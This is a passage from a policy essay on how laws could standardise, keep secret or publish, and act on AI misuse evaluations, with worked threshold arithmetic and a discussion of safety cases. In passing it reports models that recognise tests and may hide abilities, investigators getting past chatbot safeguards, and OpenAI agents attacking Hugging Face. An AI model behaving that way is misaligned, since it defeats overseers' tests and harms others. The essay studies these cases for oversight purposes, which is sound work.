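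Scoring was difficult even with fixed tools. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing outright. If a user made an innocent but unclear request, the agent could fail because it could not use the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model complied with harmful requests or that it handled ordinary ones badly. A regulator would want these two kinds of failure reported separately.

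According to AISI, agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best results, for a few combinations of model and risk, were around 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The institutes thought this might mean that models are less safe as agents. But the models, topics and amount of data also differed between the two exercises, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to using agents.

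### What should be the same everywhere

A regulator could standardise the questions, the procedure, the scoring or the way testers report results. The network's 2026 guidance is strictest about scoring, which should always be comparable. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do. This approach suits misuse tests because a better prompt can uncover a real ability, while more generous marking only raises the score.

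NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft guide AI 800-2, a voluntary document released in January 2026. The guide deals mainly with procedure, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The Princeton researchers approved of its structure but objected that it treats the number of attempts per question largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. For a legal test they are surely right, because otherwise one lucky or unlucky run could decide whether a developer can release a model.

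STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, covers reporting. It is a checklist for public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Among other things, developers should state:

- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability;
- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on;
- how they created and checked the marking criteria;
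- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score;
- how long they had to interpret the results before release.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving those out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body. They state that STREAM measures the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could therefore satisfy every item with a clear report of a poor test.

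Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. These are the right goals, but the outcome of a legal dispute would depend on how close two scores must be to count as reproducing each other, and the three terms alone don't specify that.

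Singapore's first mathematics score shows how AI 800-2, STREAM and the EU Code might each deal with a faulty result. AI 800-2 includes advice on debugging, which might have led the team to the fault before it published anything. STREAM would have had the team describe its scoring method, but the description would have left out a bug the team didn't know about. The score would have failed on reproducibility under the EU Code, but only after someone else had run the test. The institutes found the fault by comparing their code and logs. A law could require testers to keep full logs and give them to a second tester on request, even when the public can't see them.

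The network's guidance also gives the least help with the tests that matter most for misuse. It covers tests that software or another model can mark automatically. It excludes tests of safeguards and trials with people, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. These tests come closest to what an attacker does, so regulators will have to write much of the procedure for cyber ranges and laboratory trials themselves.

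A more basic objection is that any fixed standard will be out of date within months. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that no model could complete expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview did very well on them a year later. A law that listed particular tasks would soon require tests that nearly all models could pass.

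The usual reply is that a law can fix the procedure and let the regulator replace the questions. NIST moved in this direction in August 2026 with another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. That suits a company choosing a product. But two laboratories might follow the method correctly and still build different tests, so a regulator would need to issue the questions itself or approve a common set.

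New questions also change what a score means. If this year's tasks are harder, a score of 50% indicates a more capable model than it did last year. The regulator can correct for this by running several older models on both sets. If their scores drop from around 40% to around 30%, the new set is harder and the threshold has to be lowered. Open-weight models suit this purpose because anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company may withdraw a closed one. But if every older model fails the hardest new tasks, their results can't show how to adjust the highest scores, so the regulator also needs access to some of the strongest recent models.

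Parts of the procedure also become outdated, as AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens did. Requirements to repeat runs, keep logs and score on fresh questions should last much longer. A legislature could put those requirements in the statute and leave token budgets, harnesses and questions to a numbered schedule that the regulator updates. Testers would state in each report which version of the schedule they used.

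## Secret tests and public tests

If a regulator published its current test questions in a schedule, every developer could train its model to pass them. If it kept the whole schedule secret, developers, scientists and voters could not check it. Publishing a misuse test could also help attackers, because a good set of questions about attacks, with a marking scheme, is partly a guide to carrying one out.

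People who rely on a test they did not run need to trust that it measures the danger it is supposed to measure, that the testers ran it fairly, and that they treated all developers alike. Secrecy makes each of these harder to check.

### How a public test wears out

Developers train language models on more web text than anyone could read, and that text can include tests posted online and copies of them in research papers, forum posts and code repositories. Developers can delete exact copies, and some test makers put a rare string of characters in their files so that a filter can find them, but a translated or reworded question may still get through. Even an unpublished question can leak if a tester sends it to a model on the developer's servers and the developer keeps a record of it.

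Suppose a model can really solve 40% of 100 tasks, but 20 of the tasks have leaked and it has memorised their answers. It will get those 20 right and about 32 of the other 80, for a score of about 52%. In a misuse test, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer seeking approval has no reason to want it.

A developer that knows which harmful requests a tester will send can train its model to refuse those requests and close variants of them. The model may still answer the same requests in forms the test left out, and so pass despite weak safeguards. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team with a target and a deadline will tend to work on the cases the test covers.

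Volkswagen intentionally deceived American regulators, who tested a car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

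The laboratory test was still repeatable, since any laboratory that followed the cycle would have got the same clean result, but that result no longer reflected how the car behaved on the road. Apollo Research and METR found that some AI models already recognise tests, so a model's results on a predictable misuse test could also differ from its behaviour in real use, even if nobody programmed it to behave differently.

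The diesel case also supports publication. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. They could make that comparison only because the limit was public. After the scandal, the EPA kept its limits public but told manufacturers that it might also test cars on unannounced driving patterns.

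### The classified benchmark

The US government chose to keep its main test of cyber misuse secret. President Trump postponed an executive order on the subject in May 2026, saying that it "could've been a blocker" for the industry. One draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set the limit at 30 days (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

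Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, makes the "determination" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director. It is unclear from the wording whether this means setting the general threshold, deciding about each model, or both.

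The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality rules, for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

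The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

There are good reasons to classify such a benchmark. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how states attack computers, and it can test for methods it could never describe in public. Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that testers can outdo states applies less to an intelligence agency. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the May draft said that agencies had previously needed a lot of "hand holding" from AI companies, but that the government now felt ready to take a model and test it by itself.

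Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is sound. For example, they do not know how many tokens the NSA allows for each task, a setting that can greatly change the result. Developers may not be able to check the test either, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Next Web argued that the secret benchmark, the undisclosed threshold and the preview period together form a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. An American carmaker, by contrast, knows the limit on every injury measure before it builds the car.

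Hiding the questions doesn't prevent all preparation. Developers can ask about unfinished models, so a company could submit a model, adjust it and submit it again. If a model that belongs above the threshold had a 20% chance of scoring below it in any one test, it would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five independent tests. The government could prevent this by limiting submissions or counting every result. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because the White House has not published the framework.

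### Requests for the framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said there were no plans to publish it and only participating companies would get the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that went over it with the White House that day, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

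The order requires the benchmarking process, but not the framework, to be classified. Test questions have to stay hidden to keep working, but that reason for secrecy does not apply to rules about who takes part, how many times a company may submit a model, and how it can dispute a result.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it decides when to limit access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models. The senators also urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

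Four days later the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It sued on 1 September. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another non-profit, also urged the White House to publish the framework.

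In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four groups of records, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), based on the government's letter and its list of the withheld documents, counts 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it, citing the law's exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal communications.

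Some secrecy about those seven pages may be justified. They may describe the benchmark, and a developer who knew the precise threshold could aim just below it. The names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework, both of which Protect Democracy had requested, seem much less likely to help someone cheat on the test. The government maintains that it cannot reasonably separate and release any part of the records. A judge can inspect them in private and decide whether the law allows the government to withhold them all, but that ruling would not determine whether the benchmark is good.

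Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats developers alike. According to MeriTalk, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. The difference might be due to the models' abilities or to the companies' relations with the White House, and outsiders cannot tell which without the threshold and the scores. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a contest for influence among people close to the president.

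### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tested models before release and, until June 2026, published some of its findings on their capabilities. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order.

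The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House statement it printed neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The evidence for the halt is stronger than the evidence for who ordered it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, confirms that the centre has stopped publishing its research and says that Congress began asking why in August. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

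Two sources told Transformer in July that the centre's testing of frontier models continued as before. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in November it still had no permanent leader. Cairncross lost his post that month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

The centre still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it released a draft on how to evaluate uplift, which was open to public comment until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The government's assessments of current models, however, stay private.

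Published assessments let people compare different testers' findings. The UK's AISI still publishes its results. However, Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

### Arrangements between the extremes

A regulator can publish its method and keep the questions private. It would disclose the threat model, the kinds of task, the token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and a few sample questions. Scientists could then judge whether the design was sound, and developers would know what standard they had to meet. But only the test's owner, or someone the owner gave access to the questions, could check them for errors. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public.

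Private questions also have to be kept from all developers equally. Epoch AI keeps most of its FrontierMath problems unpublished, but in January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, had access to many of the problems and their solutions. A regulator that gave one developer this access would be treating the others unfairly.

Renewing the questions limits the damage from leaks and lets the regulator publish old ones. Researchers can then check the old answer key for errors, and a developer can see what the testers asked its last model. The old questions also help to detect leaks. Suppose a new model solves 80 of 100 published questions but only 60 of 100 new ones, while models trained before publication find the two sets equally hard. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than three standard errors. Developers can still train on the same type of question,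 but if that makes a model better at hacking, it should score higher on a hacking test.

Delayed release suits cyber tests better than biological ones. Once most users have patched a software flaw, publishing a task based on it gives attackers little help. A laboratory procedure can't be patched, so a regulator may never be able to publish some biology questions. Delay also makes information less useful to the public. In the lawsuit over the framework, Protect Democracy (2026) filed a declaration in which the news site Tech Policy Press argued that the records were valuable to journalism only for a limited time. A test report published after a model has been on sale for a year does little to help the public judge whether the release was wise.

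For material that must stay secret, the regulator could appoint outside reviewers with security clearance. If they saw only the questions, they could vouch only that the test was sound. They would also need the logs to judge whether the testers ran it fairly, and every developer's results to judge whether all developers were treated the same. Executive Order 14409 permits such a review, since it allows the government to share assessments with researchers, but does not require one. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters that someone other than the tester chooses them.

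Publishing a summary of results lets the public see some of the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published one in November 2026. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and tried to get help planning an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours. The GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings.

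The companies submitted written responses, which is some protection against unfair testing. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. OpenAI asked where the details in the attack plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Readers cannot answer this question about uplift without seeing the prompts and replies.

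To show that it treats developers alike, the US government could publish a list of every model it has tested under the framework, with the date, the version of the benchmark and whether the model crossed the threshold. The list would not reveal any of the test questions. Criminals would learn from it which models are best at hacking, but developers already publish such information, as OpenAI did for Astra.

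## From a score to a regulatory decision

A regulator with a valid, repeatable test still has to choose the score at which restrictions begin. The choice depends partly on whether the regulator would rather risk clearing a dangerous model or restricting a harmless one.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, published on 2 June 2026, left that choice open. Under the blueprint, a government centre would evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and objected that the evaluations depend on measurement methods that nobody has agreed on. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term, and it does not set the threshold above which a company would face these duties.

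Khan's most pressing worry is that if Congress cancelled the states' AI laws at once and the methods took years to develop, there would be no working rules in between. Definitions can take that long. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

### The cost of each mistake

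Clearing a dangerous model can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Restricting a harmless one deprives people of something useful, and sometimes of protection. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computers.

A regulator can weigh the two mistakes with three quantities. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous given its test results, H the net harm that blocking it would prevent if it is dangerous, and C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. On average, blocking does more good than releasing when

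p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If H is nine times C, the regulator should block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If H is 99 times C, the threshold falls to 1%. Weak evidence may therefore justify blocking a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not one that could help someone write scam letters.

H and C are guesses, so two sensible regulators could draw different conclusions from the same test. The rule also relies on averages, and a legislature may want more caution than that about irreversible disasters. To convert a test score into a value of p, the regulator needs to know how often the test errs and how common dangerous models are.

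### A quick screen, then experts

In its 2024 post, Anthropic proposed that companies start by running a very fast automated test on their own models. The test would cover many kinds of danger and lean towards avoiding false negatives. Any model it flagged would then get a more thorough test, probably led by human experts. Leaning this way makes sense because a false alarm only takes up an expert's time, while a dangerous model that passes the first test would skip the thorough one.

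Take an invented set of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| The screen flags | 48 | 190 | 238 |
| The experts confirm, and the regulator restricts | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Go on sale without restrictions | 8 | 931 | 939 |

The regulator restricts 61 models and is right about 42 of them, or 69%. Eight dangerous models go on sale, two because the screen missed them and six because the experts wrongly cleared them. Even a perfect screen would leave about six dangerous models on sale, unless the experts also became less likely to miss one.

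The screen's main benefits are that it saves the experts from examining 762 models and prevents many wrong restrictions. If the experts had examined all 1,000 models with the same error rates, they would have caught about 44 dangerous ones but wrongly confirmed 95 harmless ones as dangerous. This comparison assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities might get past both.

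Even if every error rate stays the same, the results depend heavily on how many models are dangerous. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the experts would correctly confirm about 8 models as dangerous and wrongly confirm about 20, so only about 30% of the restrictions would be right. If 200 were dangerous, 91% of the restrictions would be right, but 32 dangerous models would go on sale.

Nobody knows the real error rates of these screens. Measuring how often a screen misses a dangerous model requires a set of models known to be dangerous, and there have been almost no biological attacks that could show which models are. A regulator won't soon learn the error rates from experience either, since it would see at most a few dozen models a year from the roughly five frontier developers Khan counts.

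A screen also saves work only if some models get through it. For this reason, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, starts with preliminary tests that take little work. The strongest models now beat experts on most benchmarks, so a cautious screen would flag nearly all of them and leave the decision to the experts. Something like this has already happened with CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 found that most of the decision depended on the model's failures in tests run by people, such as poor strategic judgement. The newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, several models earlier.

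### When the tests do not settle the matter

When a test is inconclusive, developers have often treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help covered by its third level of safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards on. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the model is below the threshold to avoid the restrictions.

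OpenAI took the same approach to cyber risk. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

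As a precaution, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the uses it covers. Some of this monitoring was meant to guard against the model itself acting without permission, so not all of the added computing went toward preventing misuse.

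Astra's perfect score on a benchmark of exploit writing was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the flaws in training, but better evidence came within a month. OpenAI built a new test set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

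The sequence resembles Anthropic's two stages, except that OpenAI ran both and imposed restrictions after the first. One of the two ways to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge whether the result met that standard, and it chose the more cautious answer.

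Anthropic has been less cautious about CB-2 than about CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. Caution adds little burden once the safeguards exist. For CB-2, Anthropic has repeatedly judged that its models do not reach the threshold, even when it found the judgement hard, as with Mythos 5.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how much room there is for judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on his newsletter, thezvi. Participants used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which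 of its ideas were new.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but doubted that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a model that does. He also wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. That question matters to a legislature because a regulator cannot tell a cautious decision from a convenient one unless someone names the number before the test.

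In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic moved away from yes-or-no thresholds and gave more weight to overall assessments of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview. A company can work that way because it makes the final decision itself. A law has to specify when a duty begins, so it needs a threshold even if the regulator may also consider other evidence.

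A law also needs a rule for tests that do not finish in time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed the deadline. Khan objects that this makes the rule weakest when the testers are most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Without a limit, a slow or hostile agency could block any model by doing nothing. In the invented example, a model with no test result has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so a regulator who blocks models at 10% would let it go on sale, while one who blocks at 1% would not.

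### Restrictions short of a ban

Blocking a release is the most restrictive response, and developers already use less restrictive ones. Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. Another Anthropic model answers those requests instead. Organisations that need the blocked functions can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, through programmes that verify their identity. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a few testers and has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

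Having a cheaper option than blocking a model changes which decision is best. Suppose that blocking a model costs $1 billion if it is harmless and prevents $9 billion of net harm if it is dangerous. Restricting access costs $0.1 billion if the model is harmless and prevents $4.9 billion of harm if it is dangerous. On average, it is then best to release the model freely if its chance of being dangerous is below 2%, to restrict access between 2% and 18%, and to block it above 18%.

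The two-stage test sorts the 1,000 models into groups that fit these options:

| Test result | Models | Dangerous | Share | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen clears the model | 762 | 2 | 0.3% | Free release |
| The screen flags it, the experts clear it | 177 | 6 | 3.4% | Restricted access |
| The experts confirm the danger | 61 | 42 | 69% | Block |

A regulator who could only block or release models would release the 177 in the middle row, including six dangerous ones. Restricted access contains much of that danger with modest drawbacks. A model that the screen flagged but the experts cleared is still about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as one that the screen passed, and a law that treated both as "passed" would ignore that difference.

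Restricted access also produces false positives, but these affect single requests instead of whole models. A biologist whose harmless question triggers a filter loses one good answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks cannot confirm this, because it would also fall if the filter missed more harmful requests. A regulator would need to know what share of harmful requests the filter stops.

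Checking customers' identities also has limits. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An identity check might not keep out such people, since a life sciences programme is meant to admit working scientists. Anthropic could at least block them afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can neither check users' identities nor block them, so for those models the regulator again has to choose between release and a ban.

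### What a pass can promise

One objection to any legal test is that people will take a pass as proof of safety. Customers may then stop taking precautions, and a developer may point to the certificate after an attack. In the invented example, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to a little under 1%, but 8 of the 939 models that go on sale without restrictions are still dangerous.

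The pass also applies only to what the testers examined. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Testers could have rated the filters excellent without discovering that they were off for one group of users.

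A regulator can reduce the problem by making the certificate narrow. It would name the model version, the safeguards, the threat model and the date, and it would lapse when any of these changed. The regulator would also need to check that the safeguards are running wherever people use the model. Some people will misread the certificate anyway, but without a test they would have only the developer's word, which can mislead them just as badly.

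### Thresholds as targets

Once scoring above a threshold has legal consequences, developers have a reason to aim just below it. This is harmless if they do it by making the model less dangerous. For example, a company might leave virology papers out of its training data and end up with a model that is worse at virology, which is what the regulator wanted. It is a problem if developers lower the score without reducing the danger.

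The choice of measure affects how easily a developer can stay within a limit while making its model more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a December proposal by OpenAI's leaders to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the limit were on perplexity alone, a developer could make its model far more capable by improving its reasoning without changing its perplexity.

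The proposal is about superintelligence in general, but a misuse threshold based on such an indirect measure would have the same weakness. A score on realistic hacking tasks is harder to lower without also lowering the model's ability to hack. Keeping the questions secret also helps. So do graduated restrictions, because a developer gains less from scoring just under a threshold if models there also face some limits.

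Companies can also reword the threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May. There is no evidence that it did so to clear a particular model. A law should still prevent the company being tested from changing the threshold, and should require the regulator to give notice and reasons for any change it makes.

### Safety cases

A regulator could instead base its decision on the developer's whole argument for safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

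In a safety case for misuse, a company might claim that its safeguards stop nearly all attackers, that those who get past them gain little, that monitoring would catch repeated attempts, and that nobody can steal the weights. It would support each claim with evidence. The safety case therefore covers the risk that remains after safeguards, which a capability test does not measure, and it can account for how the company sells its model.

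After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

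The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. They also deal mostly with models that act against their instructions, so they are not yet a basis for deciding whether criminals could misuse a model on sale. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

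The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it, and a skilled team can make a poor argument look thorough. Long arguments are also more fragile than they look. If a case needs five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims, including that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. That claim is especially hard to check, because a list of threats can't include the ones nobody thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's guidelines but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

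Outsiders can test some of the claims separately. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research agreed in November to examine four of them at OpenAI, including the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. These claims again concern misalignment, but the method would work just as well for misuse.

A safety case cannot replace misuse tests, because its claim that attackers gain little from the model depends on those tests. Safety cases also give a regulator no common scale for comparing developers. A law could combine some benefits of both by requiring the same tests of every frontier developer and a full safety case from any whose model crosses a threshold. The regulator would then need staff who can find flaws in an argument written by people who know the model better. OpenAI's guidelines assign approval to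 the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company.

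## Independence: who pays, chooses and edits the tester

Unlike the executives who approve OpenAI's safety cases, an outside tester does not work for the developer, but it may still depend on the developer. The developer might own part of the tester, pay it, choose it, limit what it looks at, edit its report or offer its staff jobs. A government can do most of these things too.

### The parts of independence

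Any one of these ties can bias a test, even without the others. For example, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some testers will come from AI companies, and that these people usually cannot sell their shares until a certain period has passed. A laboratory with no link to OpenAI might therefore employ somebody who would lose money if a bad result delayed an OpenAI model.

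One party can also pay for a test while another chooses the tester. If a ministry pays for every test but lets the developer pick one of four approved laboratories, the developer can pick the most lenient. The laboratories will then learn that leniency brings them work, even though the money is public.

A tester may be free to report whatever it finds but not free to investigate everything. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR reviewed the incident. It takes no funding from AI companies, and its three reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI had agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how OpenAI could correct it. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, covered training, but readers had only the company's word on that subject.

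Control over publication is a separate part of independence. In summer 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models with questions that Google could not see. AVERI took no payment for the work and graded the answers itself. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. Confidentiality was reasonable for a trial of a method, but a regulator could not rely on a test whose result only the developer sees.

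Future employment is the hardest tie to detect, because there may be no agreement to disclose. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. Developers can also punish testers. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face.

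### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how testers are paid and chosen comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

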